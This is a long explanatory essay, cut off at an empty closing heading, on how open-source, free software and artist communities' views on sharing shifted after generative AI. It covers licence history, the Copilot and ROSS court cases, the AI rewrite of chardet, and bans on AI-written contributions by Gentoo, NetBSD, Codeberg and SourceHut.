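# How open-source, artist and developer communities changed their views on information freedom after generative AI

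## What these communities believed about sharing before generative AI

Information freedom is the belief that information should be open to all. It took shape among American programmers around 1960, spread through the free software and open-source movements, and by the 2000s had followers among the writers, musicians, librarians and scientists who published on the web. People who held it put code, essays and data where anyone could find them, and many defended automated copying of public web pages. In the early 2020s companies trained generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) on that material, and many of the same people began to ask for consent, payment or limits on access. How big a change that was depends on what they had believed before, which had always varied from person to person.

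The belief includes at least three norms. Under the access norm, anyone, including a machine, may read what is published. Under the reuse norm, anyone may copy it, change it and build on it. Under the reciprocity norm, anyone who draws on a shared pool should give credit or share their own work in return. A person can consistently hold one of these norms and reject another. For example, a photographer who posts pictures publicly but sues over an unauthorised print accepts access and refuses reuse.

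### The hacker ethic and Brand's remark

Accounts of these beliefs usually start with Steven Levy's *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, a journalist's history from 1984. Levy described a dozen or so young men who, in the late 1950s, stayed up all night using the TX-0, an early computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "Hacker" then meant a devoted and inventive programmer, not someone who breaks into computers. Levy drew six precepts from their habits and named them the Hacker Ethic. One of them was "All information should be free."

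Users of the TX-0 computer shared their programs for practical reasons. The machine came with almost no software, so they wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer by the console. The next person took out the best version and improved it, which saved everybody from writing the same program again. Anyone could take and reuse anything in the drawer. The users hardly needed a rule about giving back, since everyone who took from the drawer also added to it.

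Levy admitted that nobody at MIT had debated these precepts or issued a manifesto. He wrote them down about 25 years later, and some hackers disliked the result. In November 1984 about 125 hackers met in California to discuss his book, and the magazine editor Stewart Brand, who had prompted the meeting, published a transcript in *How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped* (Brand, 1985). Mark Miller, a programmer who had always thought intellectual property was a good idea, complained that Levy had "shoehorned" hackers into opposing it. Brian Harvey took the other side. He said that his version of the Logo programming language was about 90 percent his own work, but that he had started from another person's structure and from tools that others had built, and he thought the same was true of anything anybody makes.

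Most of the speakers took positions between those two. Robert Woodhead, co-author of the game *Wizardry*, would give his programming tools to anybody but wouldn't let anyone alter the finished game, because "that's my soul in that product." He compared it to a stranger painting over someone else's picture. Richard Greenblatt, whom Levy had called the archetypal hacker, wanted source code (the human-readable form of a program) open to all, with credit for each contributor and a royalty that halved every year. Dennis Brothers complained about a lack of reciprocity almost forty years before generative AI. He had given away a communications program for the Macintosh and asked for nothing in return. Another hacker asked whether he would mind if somebody improved it, distributed it and split the proceeds with him. Brothers answered that people were already doing this without splitting the proceeds,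 and that he didn't know how to handle it.

Brand's famous remark came out of this argument about money. Bob Wallace had just explained that he let people copy his word processor, PC-Write, and asked them to register for $75 if they liked it. About 1,700 had done so, and he expected to gross $225,000 that year. Brand saw a paradox. He said "information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable," since the right fact can change the life of someone who needs it. But he said "information wants to be free" too, because the cost of getting it out keeps falling, and he described the two as "fighting against each other." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that "information should be free but your time should not."

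Levy's precept is a moral claim, and Brand's remark is an observation about two economic pressures, but people soon conflated the two. Thirty years later, in *"Hackers" and "Information Wants to Be Free"* (Levy, 2014), Brand confirmed to Levy that he had been riffing on the precept. Brand repeated both halves of his remark in a 1987 book and predicted that the tension between them would not go away, according to his own record of the phrase, the Long Now Foundation's *The history of "information wants to be free"*. Ten years later, a *Wired* columnist called the free half alone the "single dominant ethic" of the digital community. Some of the most committed campaigners never liked the slogan. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow thought it undersold the practical case for looser copyright, according to *Cory Doctorow says "information wants to be free" slogan is "lazy, stupid shorthand"*.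 Because the slogan leaves out half of Brand's remark, it is an incomplete baseline for measuring later opinions.

Levy also pointed out at the conference that Steve Russell had no market to give up when he wrote the game *Spacewar* in 1961 and left the code in a drawer for others to improve. Only about fifty of the machines that could run it were ever built.

### Free software and the use of copyright to enforce sharing

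Richard Stallman, the hacker who had questioned Brothers, resigned from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab to write GNU, a complete operating system that everyone could use and change. In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) argued that the Golden Rule required him to share any program he liked with others who liked it, so he could not in good conscience sign a licence that forbade this. He also rejected the idea that authors have a right to control how people use their creations, because he thought such control amounts to control over other people's lives.

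Stallman kept GNU under copyright because a company can take a public-domain program, improve it and sell the result under a licence that forbids further copying. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that the author first claims copyright, then lets everyone use, change and redistribute the program on the condition that whoever distributes it, altered or not, passes on the same permissions. Anyone who breaks the condition is copying unlawfully. Stallman's movement calls this method copyleft, and its main licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). The movement most hostile to software ownership therefore relied on copyright law from the start, since it could not have enforced this condition without it.

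Under copyleft licences such as the GPL, the duty to share source code begins when a program is distributed. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* states that people may change a program and use it privately without telling anyone. A company that ran a modified GPL program on its own servers and sold only the service therefore did not have to release its code. The Affero GPL, a stricter licence, extends the duty to share to modified programs that people use over a network. Copyleft protects the next user's freedom but does not provide payment for the author, and the free software movement holds that a free licence must permit commercial use. A programmer who asks an AI company for payment is therefore asking for something the GPL never provided.

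### Open source and the ban on excluding anyone

In 1998 a group of programmers who thought Stallman's moral language was bad for business began promoting much the same software as "open source". The year before, Bruce Perens had written guidelines for Debian, a volunteer-built version of the Linux operating system. With light editing, these became the Open Source Definition, a list of conditions that a licence must meet.

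The sixth clause of the Open Source Definition says that a licence may not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavour. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives business and genetic research as examples, and explains that the main aim was to stop licences that kept commercial users out. Perens (1999), in *The Open Source Definition*, wrote that the software must be equally usable in an abortion clinic and by an anti-abortion organisation, and that such political arguments belong in Congress. The University of California at Berkeley had once barred the South African police from using a design program. Perens called the sentiment laudable under apartheid but still ruled such terms out, though he knew that some people found this "extremely offensive". By the same logic, a licence that shut out AI companies could not be open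 source.

The Open Source Definition is neutral on reciprocity. A licence may require changed versions to stay open, as the GPL does, or let people keep their changes private, as the Berkeley licence (BSD) does. Licences like BSD and MIT are called permissive because they allow almost any reuse as long as the author's notice stays in place. A developer who chose one had agreed in advance to let companies use the code without giving anything back. But Perens also wrote that the average programmer "would feel stupid" to put work into a program and watch its owner sell the improvement without returning anything. Many people expected reciprocity even though they chose licences that did not enforce it.

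### Conditions on creative work

In December 2002, Creative Commons, a non-profit founded by law professors and others, released free standard licences for writers, musicians and photographers. The licences let copyright holders keep some rights and waive the rest, under the label "Some Rights Reserved" (Creative Commons, 2002). Creators could choose whether to require credit and whether to allow commercial use or changes, or they could give up all rights. A share-alike option extended copyleft from software to creative works. By 2009, about 350 million works carried one of the licences, and Wikipedia had adopted the share-alike kind.

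Creative Commons named the free software movement as its inspiration, but creators' consent was part of its scheme from the start. Creators could forbid commercial use of their work, which free software and open source licenses do not allow. In the early statement of purpose in its *History*, Creative Commons rejected both total control of every use and an "anarchy" in which creators are "left vulnerable to exploitation."

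Most people who posted pictures or stories online never chose a licence, and artists and fans wrote few manifestos, so their norms are harder to document than the programmers', though the broad customs are familiar. Illustrators put finished work on gallery sites, where anybody could look at it, because an audience brought commissions and company. These communities allowed reuse within limits that everyone was supposed to know. Reposting a picture without the artist's name was bad manners, and selling prints of it was worse. Fan artists borrowed characters from studios and publishers without asking, but they policed one another over credit and over tracing, which means drawing over someone else's lines and passing off the result as one's own. They would have understood how Woodhead felt about his game.

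### Swartz's manifesto and the defence of scraping

Aaron Swartz, a programmer who had worked on the technical side of Creative Commons as a teenager, gave the access norm its most radical statement in the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (July 2008). He wrote that a handful of corporations were locking up the world's scientific and cultural heritage, and that students, librarians and scientists with access to journals had a duty to share the contents. He urged readers to download the journals and upload them to file-sharing networks as civil disobedience against unjust laws. Federal prosecutors later charged Swartz over the bulk download of academic articles through MIT's network. He took his own life in January 2013, as WBUR's *Aaron Swartz And The Open Access Movement* (2013) reported, and many programmers came to see him as a martyr to the cause.

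Swartz's manifesto opposed private control of common knowledge, and among the outrages he listed was scanning entire libraries and letting only "the folks at Google" read them. He wanted copies to reach people who had been locked out, so the manifesto does not endorse all bulk copying. A company that copies everything and keeps the collection to itself largely fits his description of the problem.

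More moderate groups defended automated copying in court. Scraping, or crawling, means collecting web pages automatically and in bulk. Search engines depend on it, and site owners who disliked it could use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to keep out. hiQ Labs, a small company, scraped public profiles on LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, to analyse which employees might leave. hiQ sued after LinkedIn told it to stop and invoked the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, which punishes access to a computer "without authorization".

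The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sided with hiQ, along with the search engine DuckDuckGo and the Internet Archive. They argued that LinkedIn's reading of the law would undermine open access to information online and threaten the bots that journalists and researchers rely on, all to protect one company's advantage over a competitor. The Daily Journal's *Scraping is just automated access and everyone does it* cited sympathetic examples: a newspaper that had measured Airbnb's effect on San Francisco rents, and ProPublica reporters who had found that Amazon's pricing algorithm hid the best deals. Another digital-rights group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), filed a brief against hiQ on behalf of the users whose profiles hiQ was collecting.

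hiQ won the famous part of the case. As Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* recounts, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that reading data open to the general public probably does not count as access "without authorization". The Supreme Court sent the case back for a second look, and Judge Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, came out the same way. Whittaker (2022), in *Web scraping is legal, US appeals court reaffirms*, reported a major win for archivists, academics and journalists.

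The headline overstated the ruling. The court was deciding on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, under one statute. Site owners could still sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract, among other things, as the lawyer Margaret Esquenet pointed out in *LinkedIn Data Scraping Case*. In November 2022 a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, and the parties settled, according to Wikipedia's *HiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month. EFF and its allies had defended the right to use machines to read public pages, but the case did not settle what people could then do with the copies.

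Across all these groups, access had the widest support. They parted over the other two norms.

| Group | Access | Reuse | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT hackers, around 1960 | Yes | Yes | A habit among colleagues |
| Free software | Yes, to source code | Yes, for any purpose | Copyleft enforces it on distribution |
| Open source | Yes, to source code | Yes, in every field of use | Optional, though many expected it |
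| Creative Commons | Yes | As far as the creator chooses | Credit or share-alike, by choice |
| Swartz | Yes, even against the law | Copying in order to share | A duty to pass on what one can reach |
| EFF and allies in hiQ | Yes, machines included | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| Artists and fan communities | Yes, for looking | Within custom | Credit expected |

### How training uses published material

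Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large collections of text, code or images until the model can produce similar material. A developer collects web pages with its own crawlers or from an existing archive, removes duplicates and junk, and cuts the text into fragments of a word or less. The model starts as billions of random numbers. Software gives it a passage, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the actual one, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. After repeating this over trillions of fragments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including computer programs. Many image generators learn in a similar way. Software adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains the model to remove it, until the model can turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture.

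The finished model does not store the original works as files, and the developer can run it without them. It can still reproduce some passages and images almost exactly, particularly ones that appeared many times in the training data. Gathering the pages seems similar to the machine reading that EFF defended, but copying them and building a product from the copies seems closer to reuse. Lawyers disagree about whether an open-source licence applies to that use.

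Model training departs furthest from the older customs on reciprocity. Every page changes the same model parameters a little, and ordinary training doesn't record whose page changed them or by how much. A model's output therefore normally lacks the author's name or the licence notice that a human copier would have had to keep. Wisniewski (2026) complains of this loss in *AI and the Destruction of the Creative Commons*. He learned to program by typing in listings from magazines, credits free software with making the modern internet possible, and writes that he now has "every incentive to not share my work."

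## Open-source licences and the training of AI models

An open-source licence gives permission on conditions, which bind only people who need the permission. Anyone who copies, changes or distributes GPL code normally needs it, but in the United States, someone whose copying counts as fair use (copying that the law allows without permission) can ignore the licence. Most of the legal argument about AI and open source is therefore about which steps between an author's repository and a company's product need permission.

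### One function from repository to closed product

In 2005 the games company id Software released the source code of *Quake III Arena* under the GPL. The code contains a function of about a dozen lines that uses an odd trick with binary numbers to calculate one divided by a square root very fast. Programmers liked the function and copied it into many other projects, sometimes without the licence.

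Reading the Quake function creates no duty under its licence, and scraping it creates hardly any, because a company that keeps its training data in house distributes nothing. Publishing a dataset does count as distribution. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2023) found that several code models were trained on The Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets, one of which includes copyleft code from GitHub. Whoever publishes such a collection can comply by leaving the notices in the files, but that doesn't help if somebody had already pasted the Quake function elsewhere without its notice.

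Training is the disputed step. If it is fair use, the GPL is irrelevant to it. If it isn't, the next question is whether the trained model is a derivative of the code, meaning a work based on it. Al-Kaswan and Izadi think it can be. In their view, publishing a model without the code's notices and under a different licence would clearly violate the original licence, and a developer who trained on code under every licence could not comply with them all, because many contradict one another.

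Even then, the ordinary GPL would require only developers who distribute a model to share it. OpenAI ran Codex, the model behind the coding assistant Copilot, on servers and sold access to it without distributing it. Developers who publish open weights (the model's internal numbers, for others to run) do distribute the model. If the GPL applied to models, it would therefore burden companies that share them more than companies that keep them private, though the Affero GPL might reach some of the private ones. Programmers also had trouble proving that a company had used their code, since in 2023 neither OpenAI nor GitHub would clarify whether Codex had trained on copyleft material.

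Soon after Copilot's launch, programmers showed that when asked for a fast inverse square root, it could output the Quake function almost word for word, followed by the wrong licence. Al-Kaswan and Izadi cite this case and another in which Copilot reproduced code without the required attribution. If the output is close enough to GPL code to count as a copy, the GPL's terms should apply to it. They don't apply to different code that does the same job, because copyright protects the way a programmer wrote something but not the underlying method. Courts have no simple test for the cases in between. The original programmer will rarely learn of such output, since it appears on someone else's screen.

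A developer who uses code suggested by Copilot may not know its licence. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) complained that Copilot did not give the sources of its suggestions, which leaves even a careful developer unable to check. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) points out that a developer can break a licence simply by accepting a recommendation.

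The GPL's requirements apply most clearly if the developer accepts the function and the employer sells the program without its source. Version 2 requires a distributed work containing GPL code to be licensed "as a whole at no charge to all third parties", and not knowing about the copy is no defence to infringement in US law. But customers receive only the compiled program, in which a dozen copied lines are hard to find. An author who finds them has to prove ownership, and the trick in the Quake function originated with programmers outside id Software. A court might also decide that such a short, practical piece of code has little protection. Even if the author wins, the company can replace the dozen lines and keep the rest of the source closed.

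Code under the MIT licence can reach the company by the same route, but the company need only keep the author's notice, which "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". A person copying the code directly can do this in a few seconds. A company that got the code from a model doesn't know whose notice to include, even if it wants to comply. The MIT author loses a credit line, while the GPL author in this example loses a claim to the company's source code.

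### The Copilot dispute

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary and the world's largest host of open-source software, announced Copilot in June 2021. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that training on public data was fair use and that the output belonged to the user, as a compiler's output does. A year later GitHub began charging for the tool.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects and enforces the GPL, responded on June 30, 2022 by calling on developers to give up GitHub. It said it had spent a year asking Microsoft and GitHub, without getting an answer, what case law supported Friedman's claim, which licences and authors were in the training set, and why Microsoft had left out its own Windows and Office code if training on any code was permissible. The Conservancy stopped using GitHub and said it would accept new member projects only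 if they had a plan to leave.

The Conservancy's call is weak evidence that its views changed. It had objected to GitHub for years, partly because GitHub's own software is closed, and it had always held that people who take copyleft code must meet the licence's conditions. With its question about Windows, it was again complaining about a lack of reciprocity.

In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in *Doe v. GitHub*. Their main claim was under section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing "copyright management information" such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. Damages under that section start at $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large for a tool with millions of users. The plaintiffs gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without the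 notices.

The court narrowed the suit over the next two years. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the original claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. In 2024, the Northern District of California rejected the DMCA claim, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown that the output was identical to their code. The court let them appeal on that claim immediately. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that this was one of the first AI questions sent to an appeals court in this way.

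The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the programmers on September 16, 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) accepted that they faced a substantial risk of injury and so had the right to sue. But he held that Copilot doesn't remove the notices, because it creates new works that never contained them. The plaintiffs also argued that the companies had stripped the notices earlier, while preparing the training data, but the court refused to consider this because they had not properly raised it. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't."

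The ruling is narrower than the celebrations suggested. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief on GitHub's side, welcomed it but conceded in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that AI-generated code can still infringe copyright, and that a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. Karen Sandler, the Conservancy's executive director, told Vaughan-Nichols that the decision is "very easy to overread". Duane O'Brien, who runs the Open Source Initiative, said that nearly every open-source licence requires people to keep the notice and that AI companies should honour this requirement. The losing side consisted of programmers, but EFF, which had also filed a brief, called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*).

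Two breach of contract claims remain before the district court, one of them for breach of the open-source licences. None of the surviving claims is for ordinary copyright infringement, so the case may end without a ruling on whether training on GPL code is fair use.

The contract claims have their own difficulties. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reported that the district court threw out the requests for unjust enrichment and punitive damages. The programmers will have to show what they lost when somebody broke the terms of code they had given away. They also need to keep their contract claims from amounting to copyright claims, because federal copyright law overrides those. A ruling in Reddit's lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic over scraping may help them. Reddit relied on contract and property law instead of copyright, and in March 2026 a federal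 judge in the same district held that copyright law did not override these claims and sent them back to a state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims*.

### Fair use and training in US courts

Judges weigh four things in a fair use case: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They usually decide AI cases on the purpose and the market effect.

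In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled within days, for quite different reasons, that companies had made fair use of books in training AI models. Judge William Alsup, in a suit against Anthropic, found the training highly transformative and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. He did not excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Judge Vince Chhabria, in a suit against Meta, thought the comparison was poor because a single company can use a model to flood the market with competing books. He ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of such harm, but warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the 13 authors have asked him for permission to appeal, citing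 the divergent rulings.

Neither piracy nor market harm is a promising argument for open-source developers. Book authors did best on piracy, but AI companies can get code from public repositories without pirating it. Market harm is also hard to show, because most of these programmers charge nothing. The exception is companies that offer code under the GPL and also sell a commercial licence for the same code to customers who want to avoid the GPL's terms. *Open Source at a Crossroads* (Kula, Reid and Treude, 2025) describes how Oracle does this with the MySQL database. If customers could get equivalent code from a model, Oracle could point to lost sales.

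On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled against the AI developer ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a legal search tool using headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that using them for a very similar purpose to build a direct competitor was not fair use.

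ROSS lost even though its tool answered questions with court opinions and did not generate text. A company can therefore infringe copyright during training without showing users the material it copied. The ruling's significance for companies such as OpenAI is disputed. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expected other plaintiffs to cite it almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the rights holders' view that the ruling should count against those companies too.

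*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favours broad access, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence when there are only a few ways to express its idea. This matters to programmers because many short functions can be written in only a few sensible ways. A court that protects a brief summary of a judge's opinion might also protect a dozen lines of code. That would make the GPL easier to enforce against AI companies, but it would also expose ordinary programmers to more legal risk when they happen to write similar code.

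No US appeals court has decided whether training a generative model on open-source code is fair use. Developers who say that such training breaks the GPL and companies that say it doesn't both still have reasonable arguments.

### Licences that forbid training

Some developers would rather ban AI training in the licence itself. Such a licence can't be open source, because the sixth clause of the Open Source Definition forbids restrictions on any field of endeavour, including training. Banning AI companies by name instead would break the fifth clause, which forbids discrimination against groups. Developers also can't just add a ban to the GPL, because version 3 lets anyone who receives the program remove extra restrictions of this kind.

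Developers had already had the same argument over cloud computing. In 2018 the database company MongoDB wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL) to stop cloud providers from selling its software as a service without contributing. Providers can still sell the service, but they must publish the source code of everything that interacts with it, which may be impossible if any of that code is proprietary. Kula and colleagues report that the Open Source Initiative, Red Hat and Debian all refused to recognise the SSPL because it discriminates against particular fields of use. When the infrastructure tool Terraform moved to a licence that limits commercial use, developers took the last open version and continued it as OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation. Before generative AI became popular, some developers were trying to stop large companies from profiting from free code, while others objected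 that this wasn't open source.

The moral case for a ban is based on what programmers intended. Al-Kaswan and Izadi argue that people who chose copyleft believed in free software strongly enough to attach a legal clause protecting it, and did not intend their code to be used commercially without attribution. Their point about attribution is sound, but their objection to commercial use is not, since the GPL had always allowed it.

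Whatever the authors intended, banning AI training in a licence has practical drawbacks. If training is fair use, a company doesn't need the licence and can ignore the ban, at least under copyright law, while the project would lose its open-source status and probably its place in distributions such as Debian. If training is not fair use, the existing GPL and MIT conditions already give authors something to enforce. A ban would then mainly affect companies that would otherwise follow the notice and sharing rules, which are the companies developers have the least reason to exclude. Al-Kaswan and Izadi also suggest an option closer to copyleft, in which companies may train on the code but must release the model under a specified licence. This option would also be unenforceable through copyright if training is fair use.

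People who argue about licences in public may not be typical programmers. *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI for Software Development* (Stalnaker et al., 2024) reports a survey of 574 developers and follow-up interviews. It describes the results as a snapshot of views at a time when the tools and people's perceptions of them were changing rapidly. A single snapshot can show how developers' views differed, but not how many developers had changed their minds since Copilot appeared.

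### Rewriting copyleft code with AI

In March 2026 a dispute over chardet, a small Python library that guesses which character set a text uses, raised a problem that no ban on training would solve. Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet in 2006 by translating a Mozilla library, and released it under the LGPL, a milder version of the GPL that lets closed-source programs use a library but requires changes to the library itself to stay open. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, had long wanted a permissive licence so that it could join Python's standard library. In 2021 he wrote that he had no way to change the licence.

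Five years later he released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite by Anthropic's model Claude, under the MIT licence. Pilgrim, who had left public life on the internet in 2011, came back to object. He argued that the maintainers knew the original too well to claim that the rewrite was independent, and that "adding a fancy code generator into the mix" gave them no extra rights.

The traditional way to copy a program's behaviour legally is a clean room. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original builds from the specification. Compaq cloned the IBM PC's basic software this way in 1982. Blanchard admitted that he had not done this, but said that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that the new code doesn't derive from the old, and that he could show this directly. Willison (2026) recounts in *Can coding agents relicense open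 source through a “clean room” implementation* that Blanchard started from an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on GPL or LGPL code, and reviewed every part. A plagiarism checker found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous release, whereas other pairs of releases had scored between 80% and 93%.

These figures are good evidence that Claude did not paste in the old code, but weaker evidence about whether it derived the new code from the old. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, observed that a translation into another programming language would also score low, though most people would still call it derived. Although Claude started from an "empty repository", it consulted one file from the old version, a list of character sets, and chardet was very probably in its training data.

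People's views of the rewrite did not depend only on their support for copyleft. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the GPL and the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL because nobody had identified any protected text that survived in the new version, though he would not have chosen the MIT licence himself. Willison leaned towards calling the rewrite legitimate but found both sides credible. Corbet thought Blanchard would have drawn fewer objections if he had published the same code under a new name. One programmer in the comments had already taken a stand against AI to prevent this kind of "copyright-washing", but admitted not knowing a "legal and effective way" to prevent it.

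Both men were defending a form of sharing. Blanchard defended the reuse norm because he wanted more people to use the library, and Pilgrim defended the reciprocity norm because he wanted improvements to remain shared. Before AI, the effort of rewriting a program protected reciprocity about as well as the licence did. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the lawyer Meeker frames the legal question as whether an AI rewrite of copyleft software can carry a more permissive licence. No court had answered that question when the dispute broke out, and Corbet doubted that Pilgrim would pay for a lawsuit that might settle it.

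Corbet expected more people to strip licences in this way if the change stood. He also noted the irony that copyleft might die by achieving part of its real goal, the end of copyright. That would require the method to work on closed software too. Willison thinks it will, and expects well-funded lawsuits once companies see their own code under threat.

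## New rules in developer projects and on developer platforms

Programmers who got little help from licences or courts still controlled their own projects and websites. A maintainer (someone who runs a project) can refuse a contribution, a hosting site can reject a project, and a company can stop publishing its source code, without waiting for a ruling on fair use. Since 2024 developers have done each of these things in response to AI. Most of the best-known new rules restrict what people may contribute to shared projects, and few restrict access to those projects or reuse of their contents.

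### Selling an archive and promising not to train

In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free, announced a deal to supply its archive to OpenAI. Some users deleted their most popular answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the protesters. They could restore the answers because everyone who posts on the site grants a permanent Creative Commons share-alike licence, which allows commercial use with credit.

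The protesters had therefore already agreed to commercial reuse. Their grievance fits the reciprocity norm, because Stack Overflow was selling OpenAI work that volunteers had given away, and OpenAI's models usually answer without naming anyone. The two companies did promise that ChatGPT would credit Stack Overflow. The protest reduced access, since programmers who search for a deleted answer can't find it, while copies of the archive were already in circulation. Two months later, Stack Overflow also restricted access by requiring people who downloaded the full archive to agree not to train language models on it.

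Members of Codeberg, a German non-profit that hosts free software as an alternative to GitHub, held two votes on AI that closed on July 22, 2026. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that the members promised never to use the code or data of projects and users to train generative models, and called such models incompatible with responsible free software development. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) remarked that Codeberg was never likely to train one.

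The promise binds only Codeberg. Anyone can still download a project from its servers with a single command, and Greshake Tzovaras and his co-authors invite people to do so. They object to crawlers that slow the site down by loading every page of every project's history. The vote doesn't rule out an AI company training on code that it downloads without slowing the site.

### Bans on AI-written contributions

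Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release, because too many looked right but were wrong. Software projects took longer to adopt rules. On April 14, 2024, the council of Gentoo, a volunteer-built version of Linux, unanimously forbade contributions made with the help of language-processing AI. Górny (2024), who announced the decision, quoted a clause that lets the council reconsider if someone makes a case for a tool that doesn't raise copyright, ethical and quality concerns. It's FOSS reported the vote as six to none and explained that models trained on copyrighted material might get Gentoo into legal trouble, that they produce plausible nonsense, and that the companies behind them waste energy and put people out of work.

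NetBSD, another volunteer-built operating system, followed in May 2024. Under its guidelines, NetBSD presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", its word for code with doubtful licensing, and developers need written approval from the core team before adding any. NetBSD has particular reason to worry because it uses a permissive licence. If a contributor accepted something like the Quake function from a model, GPL conditions could enter a system that people chose partly to avoid them.

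The Gentoo and NetBSD bans do not restrict readers or users, and an AI company can still download either system and build on it. On copyright, both projects were upholding the reciprocity norm, since they did not want to take other people's code without meeting its conditions. They gave up the habit of judging a proposed change by its content rather than by the tool that produced it, but no open-source licence had ever obliged maintainers to accept a stranger's work.

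### Hosts that turn away AI-written projects

In a more contentious second vote, Codeberg's members decided by 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to stop hosting "vibe-coded" projects, meaning software written by a model from plain-language instructions. About half of the active members voted. According to OMG! Ubuntu, the new term prohibits projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools.

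Part of the argument was about money. Greshake Tzovaras and his co-authors complain that some projects with one developer and virtually no users consume as much storage and automated testing as the largest community projects. A type of drive that Codeberg used to buy for €700 now costs €3,700, an increase they blame on AI.

Codeberg also argues that AI undermines cooperation. It says people used to share even very small tools, and others joined in to improve them. Now a programmer who needs a tool can have a model write one from scratch, and nobody maintains it afterwards. According to Codeberg, maintainers spend their time reviewing contributions that took the sender no effort, and honest contributors are accused of having used AI. It also says that models enable "license laundering", in which a model trained on copyleft code generates it again without the duty to share. The chardet rewrite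 had raised the same worry among many programmers four months earlier, though in that case a maintainer did the work and announced what he was doing.

Codeberg enforces the rule leniently and will not scan for AI-written code or delete projects en masse. Under its informal guidelines, it exempts projects that have an active community or a long history before language models, and it will probably tolerate small experiments. It no longer wants projects created by autonomous agents, projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of AI, or projects that use far more resources than their few developers could have needed for handwritten code.

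A month later, SourceHut (2026), a smaller host, went further and announced that from September 10 it would prohibit new projects from using generative AI to help produce code, bug reports or even emails. Staff made the decision after finding broad support among users in a discussion. They conceded that language models find real bugs and that many programmers report good results, and they still allow people to use a model privately to review their own work. Their biggest concern was climate damage. Their complaint about software was that companies take open-source code without regard for its licences, rent out reworked versions of it and give little back.

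SourceHut also refuses software that contains generative AI features or directly enables the use of generative AI. An open-source licence could not include such a rule, but SourceHut put it in the terms for using its servers. The program that runs SourceHut is free software, and in the announcement SourceHut invites the projects it excludes to install their own copy. The staff therefore still let anyone reuse their code, but they stopped providing their labour and hardware to people whose work they object to.

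Some open-source developers disliked this use of a host's power. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, wants GitHub to have competitors. But in *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026) wrote that infrastructure doesn't need to be democratic but should be "predictable and reasonably neutral" towards the open-source software it hosts. He accepted that Codeberg was entitled to its decision. His objection extends Bruce Perens's old argument about abortion clinics from licences to hosts, though nobody in the open-source movement had ever promised that hosts would be neutral.

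### The end of curl's bug bounty and new limits on strangers

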